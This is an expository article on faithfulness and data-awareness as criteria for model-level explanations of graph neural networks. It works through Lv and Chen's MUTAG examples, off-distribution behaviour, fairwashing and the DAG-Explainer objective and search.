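# Faithfulness and data-awareness as criteria for explaining a trained model

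## What are the two criteria for explaining a whole model?

A model-level, or global, explanation describes how a trained neural network behaves in general, not why it gave a particular answer. Researchers judge it by two criteria. It is faithful to the degree that it is true of the network, even if the network is wrong about the world. It is data-aware to the degree that it agrees with the data the network learned from. Lv and Chen (2023) introduced the term data-aware in *On Data-Aware Global Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* and showed on a set of molecules that an explanation can meet one criterion and fail the other.

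In the simplest case, the network is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels on a set of examples. For any input, the trained network returns a prediction score between 0 and 1 for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. People tend to read the score as confidence, which is risky because a network can return 0.99 for an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in its training data.

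Lv and Chen's molecules come from a small dataset named MUTAG. It holds 188 compounds that chemists tested on the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*, according to *Literature Review* (2022), a survey of graph methods in chemistry. Of these, 125 are strongly mutagenic (they cause mutations in the bacterium) and 63 are weakly mutagenic or not mutagenic. All 188 are aromatic or heteroaromatic nitro compounds, which roughly means that they combine a ring of atoms with a nitro group (NO2), a nitrogen atom bound to two oxygens.

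A molecule is a graph in the mathematical sense, a set of nodes (atoms) joined by edges (bonds). A graph neural network, or GNN, classifies graphs by passing information along the edges. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that encodes its element. Each layer mixes every atom's list with those of its neighbours, so after three layers the list reflects everything up to three bonds away. The network then pools all the lists into one, for instance by averaging, and a final stage turns the result into scores. The procedure works on graphs of any size and doesn't check their chemistry, so the network will also score a fragment of a molecule or an impossible molecule.

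### Explaining a model instead of a prediction

An instance-level explanation covers one output on one input, for example that a network classed a molecule as mutagenic because of four particular atoms. A model-level explanation, as *GCFX* (2026) and most current work on graphs use the term, does not depend on any specific sample. For example, *GNNInterpreter* (2022) claims that a network trained on MUTAG treats NO2 groups as evidence for the mutagenic class. The paper tested this claim with six sets of 1,000 artificial graphs, which contained from zero to five NO2 groups and otherwise followed the same settings. The network became more certain of the mutagenic class as the number of groups increased, and it seemed to lean towards the non-mutagenic class until there were enough of them.

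Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, notes that someone affected by a decision wants an account of that decision, whereas a developer looking for biases wants an account of the whole model. Lv and Chen similarly note that, in deployment, a domain expert can use a model-level explanation to look for systematic errors without working through many separate cases. However, Camburu doubts that any simple account can capture all the irregularities of a highly non-linear model, so a good general description may still be wrong about a given molecule.

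Model-level explanations take several forms. For a network trained on MUTAG they might be:

- a generated input, such as an artificial molecule that a program builds to get the highest possible score for the mutagenic class;
- a typical example, either a real molecule or a subgraph (a part of a graph, here a fragment such as a ring) that stands for the class;
- a rule, such as "mutagenic if it contains at least two NO2 groups";
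- a simpler substitute model, for instance a small decision tree trained to copy the network's outputs;
- a ranking of features by how much they matter to the network overall.

An explanation in the form of a rule or a decision tree makes a definite prediction about every molecule, but one in the form of a generated molecule makes no prediction until somebody decides what that molecule is an example of. This is one reason researchers have found faithfulness hard to define.

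### Faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. This is more an intuition than a definition. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) surveys more than 110 explanation methods and finds no consistent formal definition in use. Researchers mostly define faithfulness by whichever test they run, and they use the word in at least three different senses.

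Lv and Chen use the narrowest definition of faithfulness. They write an explanation as a pair *e* = (*s*, *c*), where *s* is a subgraph and *c* is the class it is meant to explain. Its faithfulness is the score the network gives to *c* when *s* alone is the input, so "score faithfulness" is a safer name. They argue that only a very confident score justifies concluding that the subgraph is critical to the network's decisions in general. That is a large step, though, because the score measures the network's response to the subgraph alone, not to whole molecules that contain it.

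Fidelity closes some of that gap. It is the share of a stated set of inputs on which the explanation, used as a predictor, gives the same output as the model. For rules and decision trees, fidelity can be computed directly. For explanations that cannot run as programs, Jacovi and Goldberg point to forward simulation, a substitute from earlier work in which people try to predict the model's output from only the input and the explanation. Fidelity is specific to the set of inputs, so a rule that matches the network's outputs on MUTAG may not match them on other chemicals.

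The strictest reading of faithfulness requires an explanation to match the model's internal mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish "behavioural faithfulness", where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from "explanatory faithfulness", where they also go through the same steps. They define an explanation as explanatorily faithful over a data distribution to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the network's actual values there. Matching outputs do not guarantee this, and Lyu and colleagues give sorting algorithms as a trivial counterexample, since two of them can return the same sorted list for every input while using entirely different steps. A typical molecule or a ranking of features has no intermediate steps, so most of the forms listed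 above cannot be faithful in this sense.

On any of these readings, faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation and necessarily loses information, so it will always disagree with the model on some input. Counterexamples can therefore be found for every method. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough, for which models and over which inputs.

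### Data-awareness

Data-awareness has two parts. An explanation should occur in the training data, and it should separate the classes there. Lv and Chen measure both by counting. The support of an explanation (*s*, *c*) is the set of graphs that contain *s* and that the network assigns to class *c*. Its denial is the set of graphs that contain *s* and that the network assigns to some other class. From the sizes of the two sets they compute

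self-support = support / (support + denial).

A self-support of 1 means every graph in the dataset that contains the fragment gets the class in question. A fragment that occurs in none of the graphs has no support and no denial, so its self-support is undefined.

This measure uses the network's own class assignments, not the true labels. Discrimination, as Lv and Chen count it, therefore depends partly on the network, whereas occurrence depends only on the dataset. Using assigned labels makes little difference on MUTAG, where their two networks reached training accuracies of 96.3% and 97.9%, but it would make a large difference for a poor classifier. A fragment can also have a high self-support without helping to distinguish the classes. If a network classified all of MUTAG correctly, a fragment present in every molecule would have a self-support of 125/188, or about 0.66.

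### Plausibility, accuracy and the missing ground truth

Both criteria differ from plausibility, which *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines as being convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful. Lyu and colleagues separate faithfulness from plausibility with two extreme cases. A printout of all the network's weights is perfectly faithful but convinces nobody. Asking people how they would have decided, then presenting their answer as the network's reasoning, gives a perfectly plausible explanation that has nothing to do with the network.

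Plausibility and data-awareness are harder to separate, because Lv and Chen defend data-awareness partly by its effect on users, who may reject a decent network if its explanation breaks the rules of their field. But one can count occurrences in a dataset without consulting anyone, and the count can contradict what experts expect. For MUTAG, according to *A systematic investigation of molecular encoding methods for drug property predictions* (2026), chemists expect nitro and related nitrogen–oxygen groups to act as direct warning signs, with aromatic rings as the scaffold that supports them. A ring with an NO2 group attached is thus about as plausible as an explanation can be, yet it is useless for telling the classes apart.

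Accuracy is independent of both criteria. Camburu describes a medical dataset in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals treated them faster. If a network learned that pattern, the explanation "asthma lowers the predicted risk" would be faithful to the network and agree with the data, but acting on it would be dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this independence that a faithfulness test should not use human-provided correct labels, since an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

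Ideally, we would check an explanation against a ground truth, which is an explanation already known to be correct. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) observes that there rarely is one outside synthetic settings. This is because a neural network's procedure emerges from training and nobody wrote it down. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the procedure well enough to check an explanation would not need the explanation.

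Synthetic datasets only partly help. Lv and Chen also use one in which graphs are labeled by whether they contain a closed loop. The rule that determines the labels is therefore known, but a network might reach the same labels in some other way. *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (2025) accordingly treats "predictive faithfulness" and "ground-truth faithfulness" as separate things to evaluate.

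Even when we know a model's procedure completely, there may be more than one correct explanation of its output. Camburu imagines a program that scores a film review 0.7 if it contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good" but not "nice", and 0 if it contains neither. If a review contains both words, it is reasonable to say that "nice" alone produced the score, and equally reasonable to say that "good" mattered too, because the score would still have been 0.6 without "nice".

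### Three failures on MUTAG

Lv and Chen introduce the conflict between the criteria with three explanations that existing methods gave for the mutagenic class.

A method called SubgraphX gave a ring of six carbon atoms as an explanation for the mutagenic class. Such rings are common in chemistry, but the network does not classify this one as mutagenic. When the ring is the only input, its score for that class is 0.0028.

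XGNN, which builds artificial graphs, produced a molecule with the opposite defect. All of XGNN's outputs on MUTAG score 1.0, but none of them occurs in the data. The one Lv and Chen examine could not exist, because it has oxygen atoms with four and six bonds, and oxygen can form at most two.

The explanation from GNNExplainer, a carbon ring with an NO2 group attached, scores 0.99998 and occurs in 91.2% of the mutagenic molecules, but it also occurs in 84.1% of the non-mutagenic ones. With MUTAG's class sizes, those percentages come to 114 and 53 molecules. So 68.3% of the molecules with the fragment (114 of 167) are mutagenic, against 66.5% of the whole dataset, and the fragment is almost no help in predicting mutagenicity. A rule that calls a molecule mutagenic if it contains the fragment gets 124 of the 188 molecules right, one fewer than a rule that calls every molecule mutagenic. These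 counts use the true labels, but the networks agree with the labels so closely that the rule's fidelity is probably not far above 66%. Lv and Chen class this as a failure on the data side. It is equally a failure to describe the network, and score faithfulness does not detect it.

The fragment is so common in MUTAG because the dataset contains only aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) reports that a benzene ring with NO2 is the only discriminative pattern in a different dataset, Mutagenicity, which has 4,337 molecules. Both that paper and *MAGE* (2024) shorten the name of this second dataset to "Mutag". Whether an explanation is data-aware depends on the dataset, and the conclusion for this fragment is the opposite in Mutagenicity from what it is in MUTAG.

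Lv and Chen call an explanation without faithfulness "invalid and meaningless" and one without data-awareness "not trustworthy or convincing". "Invalid" is a criticism of the explanation itself, while "not convincing" describes the reader's reaction to it. An explanation without data-awareness can still establish something true, as XGNN's impossible molecule does by showing that this network gives a top score to a molecule that cannot exist.

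The choice of examples is also somewhat unfair. Lv and Chen themselves classify SubgraphX and GNNExplainer as instance-level methods, built to explain single predictions, so it is unsurprising that their outputs describe a class poorly. But Glocal, a model-level method built to describe classes, had the same problem on a second dataset, which simulates epidemics among high-school students. One contact pattern it produced for the high-risk epidemic scored only 0.5164, and another occurred in 66 high-risk graphs but also in 37 ordinary ones.

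An explanation can meet both criteria at once, at least as Lv and Chen measure them. Their example is a fragment of two oxygen atoms joined by one carbon, which scores 1.0 and occurs only in mutagenic molecules. It has no ring and no nitrogen, so a chemist who expected a nitro group would probably not have guessed it. Lv and Chen designed a search method, DAG-Explainer, to find more fragments like this one.

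## Why can an explanation meet one criterion and fail the other?

Training determines how a network behaves on inputs like those in its dataset but leaves its behaviour on other inputs largely undetermined. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the network only on inputs unlike the data, or fit the data without being faithful to the network. A model with two features can show both cases.

Suppose a dataset has two features, x1 and x2, that range from 0 to 1 and are equal in every training example, and the correct output is their shared value. Models that output x1, x2 or 3·x1 − 2·x2 all fit this dataset perfectly. For instance, when both features are 0.7, the third model outputs 2.1 − 1.4 = 0.7. The possible inputs fill a unit square, but the training inputs all lie on its diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At the corner (1, 0), outside the training data, the three models output 1, 0 and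 3.

### Training constrains a model only where there are data

These models give identical outputs on the diagonal, where x1 = x2, so testing them there cannot distinguish them. More data of the same kind would not help, and neither would the usual check on held-out examples (ones kept back from training), because those also lie on the diagonal.

There are also far more than three candidates. The quantity x1 − x2 is zero on every training input, so adding any multiple of it to a model leaves the training error unchanged. Every model of the form

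x1 + λ(x1 − x2)

fits the data, whatever the number λ. Setting λ to 0, −1 and 2 gives x1, x2 and 3·x1 − 2·x2. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, use the same construction and extend it to data that lie on a curved surface. Their theorem concerns the gradient, the list of how fast a model's output changes as each feature changes. For any classifier with bounded slopes, they prove, there is another that gives the same output on all the data but whose gradient there is close to any target one chooses. If the data vary in d directions and the input has D features, the mean squared gap between gradient and target is at most d/D, after rescaling. In the two-feature example that is 1/2, a weak guarantee, but images have thousands of pixels and probably vary in far fewer directions.

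The theorem is about which models exist, not which ones training produces. In the two-feature example, the model that training produces depends on the random starting weights. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts each weight in proportion to the value of its feature, so with equal features both weights get the same adjustment at every step. Training brings their sum to 1 but leaves their difference unchanged. Weight decay, a common addition that pulls all weights towards zero, would shrink the difference and lead to roughly 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) makes the related prediction that neural networks extrapolate badly in directions the training data did not cover.

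Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of divergence in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal numbers but wrong nesting, such as "())(". One cluster of networks accepted nearly all of these strings, as counting implies, and another rejected most. Depth, weight decay and the random seed all influenced which rule a network followed.

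On the unusual strings, a small third cluster of networks accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. They cannot have used that rule on ordinary strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones. These networks therefore followed one rule on the data and a cruder one elsewhere, so a correct account of their behaviour on ordinary strings would be wrong about the unusual ones.

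A model's internals can also provide evidence about its rule. Using only ordinary strings, Li and colleagues could often predict a network's rule from its attention patterns, which record how strongly it weighs each symbol. This is an exception to the claim that data cannot separate such models, but the task was synthetic and they knew the candidate rules. When they replaced the attention patterns with uniform ones, accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average, and the effect on ordinary strings was only weakly correlated (0.24) with the effect on unusual ones. A component that seems unimportant on the data may therefore matter a great deal on other inputs.

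### Maximising a score seeks extreme inputs

Some explanations come from a search for the input with the highest output. A linear model on a square always has its maximum at a corner, and for 3·x1 − 2·x2 that corner is (1, 0), where the output is 3. On the data, the maximum is 1, at (1, 1). The search result correctly shows that x2 lowers the model's output. No real case could reveal this, because x2 never rises in the data without x1 rising too. The output at (1, 0) is 1 + λ, so one test there identifies the model completely. But somebody who took (1, 0) for a typical high-output case would be wrong about every case in the dataset.

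The search can end at an input unlike the data even when the model has no such peculiarity. If the model's output is simply x1, every input with x1 = 1 gives the maximum output. A search that starts at (0.5, 0.2) and follows the gradient upward stops at (1, 0.2). It never changes x2, because the output doesn't depend on x2.

Without the limits of the square, 3·x1 − 2·x2 would have no maximum, and many neural networks are similar. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) explains why for networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into regions and applies a linear formula in each. The outermost regions are unbounded, so their formulas continue indefinitely into space that contains no data. Earlier work that the paper summarises proved that ReLU networks can be arbitrarily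 confident far from the training data.

More data mostly improves the fit inside the training range. In one experiment, small networks learned the curve x² from between 5 and 150 points. With more points, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of usable bends in the fitted line rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data put the bends in better places, but the bends were useful only where there were training points.

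A program that builds graphs can keep adding bonds to a molecule, even though molecules have no continuous coordinates to push to an extreme. The oxygen atoms with four and six bonds in XGNN's molecule seem to be the discrete equivalent of the corner (1, 0).

### A fragment is itself an unusual input

Lv and Chen's score faithfulness requires no search but has a related problem. It scores a fragment by removing the rest of the molecule. The equivalent with two features is to keep one and set the other to 0. From the real input (1, 1), keeping only x1 gives (1, 0) and keeping only x2 gives (0, 1). The model 3·x1 − 2·x2 outputs 1 for the whole input, 3 for x1 alone and −2 for x2 alone. A high value of x2 therefore gets the lowest possible score on its own, even though it is present in the highest-scoring real case.

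Lv and Chen take their candidate fragments from the training graphs, so each fragment occurs inside some training molecule. They reason that this makes the candidates comply with the data distribution, but a fragment need not resemble a whole training molecule. No molecule in MUTAG consists of just two oxygens and a carbon, or of a bare ring of six carbons, so the scores of 1.0 and 0.0028 for those two fragments are for out-of-distribution inputs. The ring's low score may reflect the absence of the rest of the molecule more than a lack of influence of the ring on the network's prediction. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) found that a network trained on MUTAG classed some valid toxic fragments as non-toxic.

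### Correlated features support explanations the model does not use

An explanation can also fit the data without being true of the model. One example is the rule "the output is high when x2 is high", offered as an explanation of the model x1, where an output counts as high if it exceeds 0.5. The model ignores x2, but the rule is never wrong on the training data, so its fidelity there is 100%. Its self-support, counted over training examples, is 1.

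The error appears only when the two features differ. If x1 and x2 vary independently and evenly over the square, the rule's fidelity to the model x1 falls to 50%, no better than chance. For the model 3·x1 − 2·x2, fidelity falls from 100% to 33%, because raising x2 lowers the output.

A company could exploit this gap. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) describes LaundryML, a program that searches for simple substitute models which match an unfair model's decisions as closely as possible but appear fairer. If x1 were an applicant's gender and x2 a permitted feature that always matched it, the rule about x2 would match every decision without revealing that the model used gender. Real features rarely match exactly, so the company would normally have to give up some fidelity to appear fairer.

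Anders and colleagues show how to get a similar result by changing the model instead of the explanation. They imagine a bank that scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a feature for taxes, which are always 0.4 times income, and then adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. This term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights are now 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1,000 on taxes, so a gradient explanation makes the decision look almost purely financial. The gradient is accurate, because the new model's score would change sharply if an applicant's taxes were not 40% of income, but no such applicant exists.

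Their remedy keeps only the part of the gradient that runs along the data. In the two-feature example, the full gradient is (1 + λ, −λ), and its part along the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5) for every λ. The bank's trick no longer works, but the explanation gives x2 half the credit even when λ = 0 and the model ignores x2. Shapley values, a popular way of dividing a prediction among features, involve the same choice between faithfulness and data-awareness.

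### Shortcuts and errors

An explanation may also look wrong because the model is wrong. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't the one people meant the model to learn. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the two-feature one. Each image contains three handwritten digits. The first is a pointer that selects the left digit if its own value is small (0 to 4) and the right digit if it is large (5 to 9). The correct label depends on whether the selected digit is large. In the training images, large digits are close to red and small ones close to green, so colour and shape predict the same label.

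Image networks trained on up to 60,000 of these pictures made no errors on held-out pictures, but they had learned colour rather than shape. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers disagreed with the shape rule on 26% of the edits, as often as a rule based only on colour would. When one digit in ten had a random colour, the error on edited images fell to 3% as the dataset grew, because the training data now contained cases that distinguished colour from shape.

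Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove a limit on methods that see only the data. If two models fit the data but disagree on some share of the possible interventions (here, edits to the image), any such method must be wrong on at least half that share for one of the models, however large the dataset is. The classifiers "x1 is high" and "x2 is high" disagree on half the square, so by the same reasoning any account derived from the diagonal alone is wrong on at least a quarter of the square for one of them.

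The explanation "the network uses colour" is therefore faithful, though anyone who knows what a digit is would object to it. It also fits the data, where colour separates large digits from small ones very well. Lv and Chen treat contradicting the data and violating the rules of a field as one kind of failure, but an explanation that describes a shortcut can violate the rules without contradicting the data. Counting occurrences in the training set will not expose the shortcut, because the training set contains the same pattern.

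A plain error does conflict with the labels. Suppose a badly fitted model outputs x1 + 0.2, so the rule "high when x1 exceeds 0.3" describes it exactly. If the training examples are spread evenly along the diagonal, the rule contradicts the correct labels on a fifth of them. The rule's self-support is still 1 because it is calculated from the model's outputs. With the correct labels it would be 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. An explainer that selected rules for agreement with the correct labels would replace this rule with "high when x1 exceeds 0.5", which would hide the model's error.

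### Over which inputs must an explanation be true?

The table gives an example of each combination, first for the model x1 and then for a network that learned colour from Khanzadeh and colleagues' digits. "Faithful" here means true of the model on every input, including inputs that never occur.

| | Data-aware | Not data-aware |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "The output is high when x1 is high." / "Red digits count as large." | "The output is 1 at (1, 0)." / "A red 2 counts as large." |
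| **Not faithful** | "The output is high when x2 is high." / "The digits 5 to 9 count as large." | "The output is 1 at (0, 1)." / "A green 9 counts as large." |

The two statements about x1 and x2 in the data-aware column are equally accurate on the training data. They are in different rows only because their accuracy differs on inputs outside that data, so calling one of them unfaithful assumes that those inputs matter. Whether an explanation is faithful therefore depends on which inputs it must be true for.

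Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, explicitly define faithfulness relative to a distribution of inputs. They suggest that an explanation of an animal recogniser might reasonably leave out marsupials in North America but not in Australia. They also split a standard dataset of people's incomes into two populations with different proportions of high earners and compared four instance-level methods on each. They measured consistency, the chance that two people with the same explanation also get the same prediction. Anchors did best in one population, at 0.934, and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, did best in the other, at 0.885.

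The relevant inputs can also change after someone has checked the explanation. In the bank example, an explanation of the altered model that covers only past applicants can omit the tax term, because it has never affected a decision. If the tax rate then rose from 40% to 41%, that term would subtract 10 from the score of an applicant whose income feature is 1, while gender would still add or subtract only 0.9.

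## How can both criteria be put into one score?

One approach is to measure each criterion as a number, take a weighted sum, and search for the explanation with the highest total. Lv and Chen's DAG-Explainer does this for graph neural networks. To explain a class, it looks for a set of graph fragments that get high scores from the network, cover many graphs of the class and rarely occur in graphs of other classes. On the MUTAG dataset, it found fragments with perfect values on both criteria. But those values depend on how it measures the criteria, and changing the weights can change which set it chooses.

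DAG-Explainer builds on Glocal, an earlier method by the same researchers. *On Glocal Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Lv, Chen and Cao, 2022) requires a fragment to be faithful to the network and general, meaning that many graphs share it. Part of Glocal's search removes a fragment from real graphs and checks how the network's output changes. Glocal then chooses fragments as in the set cover problem, aiming to cover all the graphs at the lowest total weight. Generality alone does not penalize a fragment for being just as common in the other class. DAG-Explainer adds that penalty and replaces the removal test with score faithfulness, which is the network's score for the fragment on its own.

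### Which fragments can compete

The candidates are subgraphs that recur in the dataset, which a standard program called gSpan lists. Lv and Chen kept those with three to seven nodes. On MUTAG, they required a subgraph to occur in at least 1% of the 188 molecules, which means at least two. On their other datasets, the threshold was 10%.

The network then scores each fragment alone, and the fragment becomes a candidate for the class with the highest score. The bare ring of six carbons has a mutagenic score of 0.0028, so it can only be a candidate for the non-mutagenic class. With two classes, every candidate has a score of at least 0.5 for its class.

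This step rules out some explanations before the search begins. Amara and colleagues observed that a network can classify a toxic fragment as non-toxic when the fragment stands alone. DAG-Explainer can never return such a fragment as an explanation of the mutagenic class, even if the network classifies every molecule that contains it as mutagenic.

### The four terms of the objective

Let |I| be the number of graphs in the dataset, |C| the number of candidates for the class, and |E| the number of fragments in a proposed set E. Lv and Chen compute four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

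- F(E) = (sum of the fragments' scores) / |E|, the average score faithfulness;
- S(E) = (number of graphs in the support of at least one fragment) / |I|;
- D(E) = 1 − (sum of the fragments' denials) / (|I| · |C|);
- Z(E) = 1 − |E| / |C|, which favours small sets because people can understand them more easily.

The objective is their weighted sum:

J(E) = F(E) + λ1·S(E) + λ2·D(E) + λ3·Z(E).

The weights λ1, λ2 and λ3 are zero or positive. F represents faithfulness, and S and D together represent data-awareness. S counts each graph once, even if it contains several of the fragments, so S is higher when the fragments cover different graphs.

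Suppose there are 100 graphs and 10 candidates, including A and B. A has a score of 1.00, a support of 15 graphs and no denials. B has a score of 0.90, a support of 40 graphs and 10 denials. No graph contains both. A has the higher score and the higher self-support (1.0 against 0.8), but B covers more of the class.

| Set | F | S | D | Z | J with all weights 1 | J with λ1 = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
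| A | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 3.05 | 2.93 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 3.19 | 2.87 |
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 3.29 | 2.85 |

With equal weights, the pair is best and A alone is worst. Lowering the weight on support to 0.2 swaps their ranks. The best explanation changes from the pair to A at λ1 = 0.4. Neither the network nor the data determines the weights, so the explanation chosen for this class depends partly on a preference for broad or clean explanations.

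Overlap also affects the score. If all 15 of A's graphs also contained B, the pair would cover only 40 graphs and its J would be 3.14 with equal weights. B alone would then score highest, at 3.19.

B's ten denials lower the score by only 0.01, although a fifth of the graphs that contain B belong to the wrong class. Lv and Chen call D the "average denial", but the formula divides by the number of candidates, not by the number of fragments in the set. Each additional graph in the support adds 0.01 to the score, and each additional denial subtracts 0.001. With 1,000 candidates, a denial would subtract only 0.00001. In the example, A alone would beat the pair only if λ2 exceeded 25. The penalty for size also shrinks as the number of candidates grows, so a lower mining threshold, which admits more candidates, reduces the penalties for both denials and extra fragments unless somebody also changes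 the weights.

### Searching for the best set

A computer can try all 1,023 non-empty sets of ten candidates, but a hundred candidates form about 10^30 sets, which is too many to try. Lv and Chen state that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. They argue that J belongs to a family of functions that includes hard cases, but this alone does not make J hard. A special case supports their conclusion better. If all candidates had the same score and no denials, and covering one more graph were always worth adding another fragment, the best set would be the smallest one that covers every graph the candidates can cover. Finding that set is the minimum set cover problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

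DAG-Explainer therefore uses an approximate method called RandomGreedy, with a limit of k rounds:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. For every remaining candidate, compute its marginal gain, the amount by which J would rise if it joined the set.
3. Put the k candidates with the largest gains into a pool, but leave out any that would lower J. If there are fewer than k, fill the pool with dummies that change nothing.
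4. Pick one member of the pool at random. Add it to the set, or leave the set as it is if the pick is a dummy.
5. Repeat until k rounds have passed or no candidate can raise J.

Lv and Chen set k to (|C| + 1)/2, rounded up, so the pool in the first round usually holds the better half of the candidates. In the example, k is 6. Suppose A is picked first and, of the others, only B would still raise J. The pool then holds B and five dummies, so B has a one-in-six chance in each of the five remaining rounds, or about a 60% chance of being picked at all. Results can therefore differ considerably from one run to the next.

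To make the result more stable, Lv and Chen run the method 1,000 times and choose among the outputs by vote. Each output set E gives each of its fragments 1/|E| of a vote, and the final explanation is the output whose fragments have the highest average vote. This last step does not use J. The vote also favours small sets, since an output that contains only the fragment with the most votes has a higher average than any larger output. For one of the MUTAG networks, the runs returned 18.5 fragments on average, but the final set has four.

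### A guarantee of almost nothing

Lv and Chen also give a lower bound on the average quality of RandomGreedy's result. The bound relies on a theorem from Santiago and Yoshida's *Weakly Submodular Function Maximization Using Local Submodularity Ratio* (2020). A function is submodular if an item never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. S is submodular because other fragments may already cover some of a new fragment's graphs, but the average score F is not. Santiago and Yoshida studied a weaker property, which limits how far the gain from adding several items together can exceed the sum of their separate gains.

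From this theorem, Lv and Chen derive that the expected J is at least

(1 − (|C| + 1)/(2k))^(k − 1)

times the best possible J, provided that k is at least (|C| + 1)/2. They then choose the smallest k that satisfies this condition. When |C| is odd, k equals (|C| + 1)/2 exactly, so the expression in brackets is zero and so is the guarantee. With 11 candidates, for instance, k is 6 and the bound is (1 − 12/12)^5 = 0.

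With an even number of candidates, the bound is positive but tiny. For 10 candidates it is (1/12)^5, or about four millionths, and it would approach only 0.4% even if k grew without limit. By comparison, A alone has 93% of the pair's J in the example with equal weights. Lv and Chen improve on the earlier bound in the limit of large k, but neither bound gives a user any practical assurance.

The proof also has a gap, because Lv and Chen assume that a sum of weakly submodular functions is weakly submodular, whereas Santiago and Yoshida prove this only under conditions that J does not meet. A small example shows how it can fail. The example again has 100 graphs, 10 candidates and equal weights, with three fragments that have no denials and share no graphs. P has a score of 1 and a support of 10, while Q and R each have a score of 0.51 and a support of 30.

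P alone has a J of 3.00. Adding Q lowers it to 2.955, because coverage rises by 0.3 but the average score drops by 0.245 and the size term by 0.1. Adding R instead has the same effect, but adding both raises J to 3.073. J is therefore not weakly submodular, because weak submodularity requires that if Q and R raise J together, at least one of them raises it alone. If no other candidate helps, a run that starts with P stops there and misses the better set, while a run that starts with Q can reach it.

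Lv and Chen provided better evidence that the search works by comparing DAG-Explainer with an exhaustive search on a synthetic dataset with few candidates. The final explanations were identical. Many of these comparisons involved ten candidates or fewer, so they provide little evidence about datasets with hundreds, but they suggest that poor optimisation is not the main weakness on small problems.

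### Setting the weights

Lv and Chen choose the weights by coordinate ascent, which adjusts one weight at a time while the others stay fixed. They do this on a sample of the candidates, using 20% for two of their datasets and 10% for the third. They seek to minimise the share of denials while keeping the average score above 0.95, the self-support above 0.5, and the number of fragments below 10% of the number of graphs in the class.

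Tuning for few denials compensates for the tiny penalty in D. However, the conditions are weak. A fragment that occurs in every molecule of MUTAG has a self-support of about 0.66, so with a score of 1.0 it would pass the conditions on score and self-support even though it can't distinguish one molecule from another.

Lv and Chen intend the weights to vary with the user. Someone who wants to see more of what the network learned can ask for high support, and someone interested in the difference between classes can ask for low denial. This is reasonable, but two people can then get different explanations of the same network, and neither is necessarily wrong.

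### Results on three datasets

The experiments used MUTAG, the synthetic closed-loop dataset (isAcyclic) and the simulated epidemics (Highschool). In isAcyclic, the graphs with a loop include grids, wheels and ladders, and those without one include stars, paths and trees. In Highschool, an infected student passes on the ordinary epidemic with probability 0.2 per contact and the high-risk one with probability 0.8.

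For each of isAcyclic and MUTAG, Lv and Chen trained a GCN and a GIN, two common kinds of graph neural network that combine neighbours' information in different ways. For Highschool, they trained a GINE, a version of GIN that also uses edge labels. All five networks had training accuracies above 96%. Lv and Chen compared their method with Glocal and XGNN, but left XGNN out on Highschool because it cannot choose edge labels.

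The results for the mutagenic class of MUTAG were:

| Network | Method | Average score | Self-support | Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Glocal | 1.000 | 0.665 | 1 |
| GCN | XGNN | 1.000 | not in the data | – |
| GCN | DAG-Explainer, mean of 1,000 runs | 0.997 | 0.936 | 18.5 |
| GCN | DAG-Explainer, final set | 1.000 | 1.000 | 4 |
| GIN | Glocal | 0.959 | 0.333 | 1 |
| GIN | XGNN | 1.000 | not in the data | – |
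| GIN | DAG-Explainer, mean of 1,000 runs | 1.000 | 0.917 | 3.2 |
| GIN | DAG-Explainer, final set | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2 |

Glocal's fragment for the GCN occurs in every molecule, so its self-support is 125/188. The four fragments from DAG-Explainer occur only in molecules that the GCN classes as mutagenic. The penalty for denials therefore appears to work as intended on this dataset.

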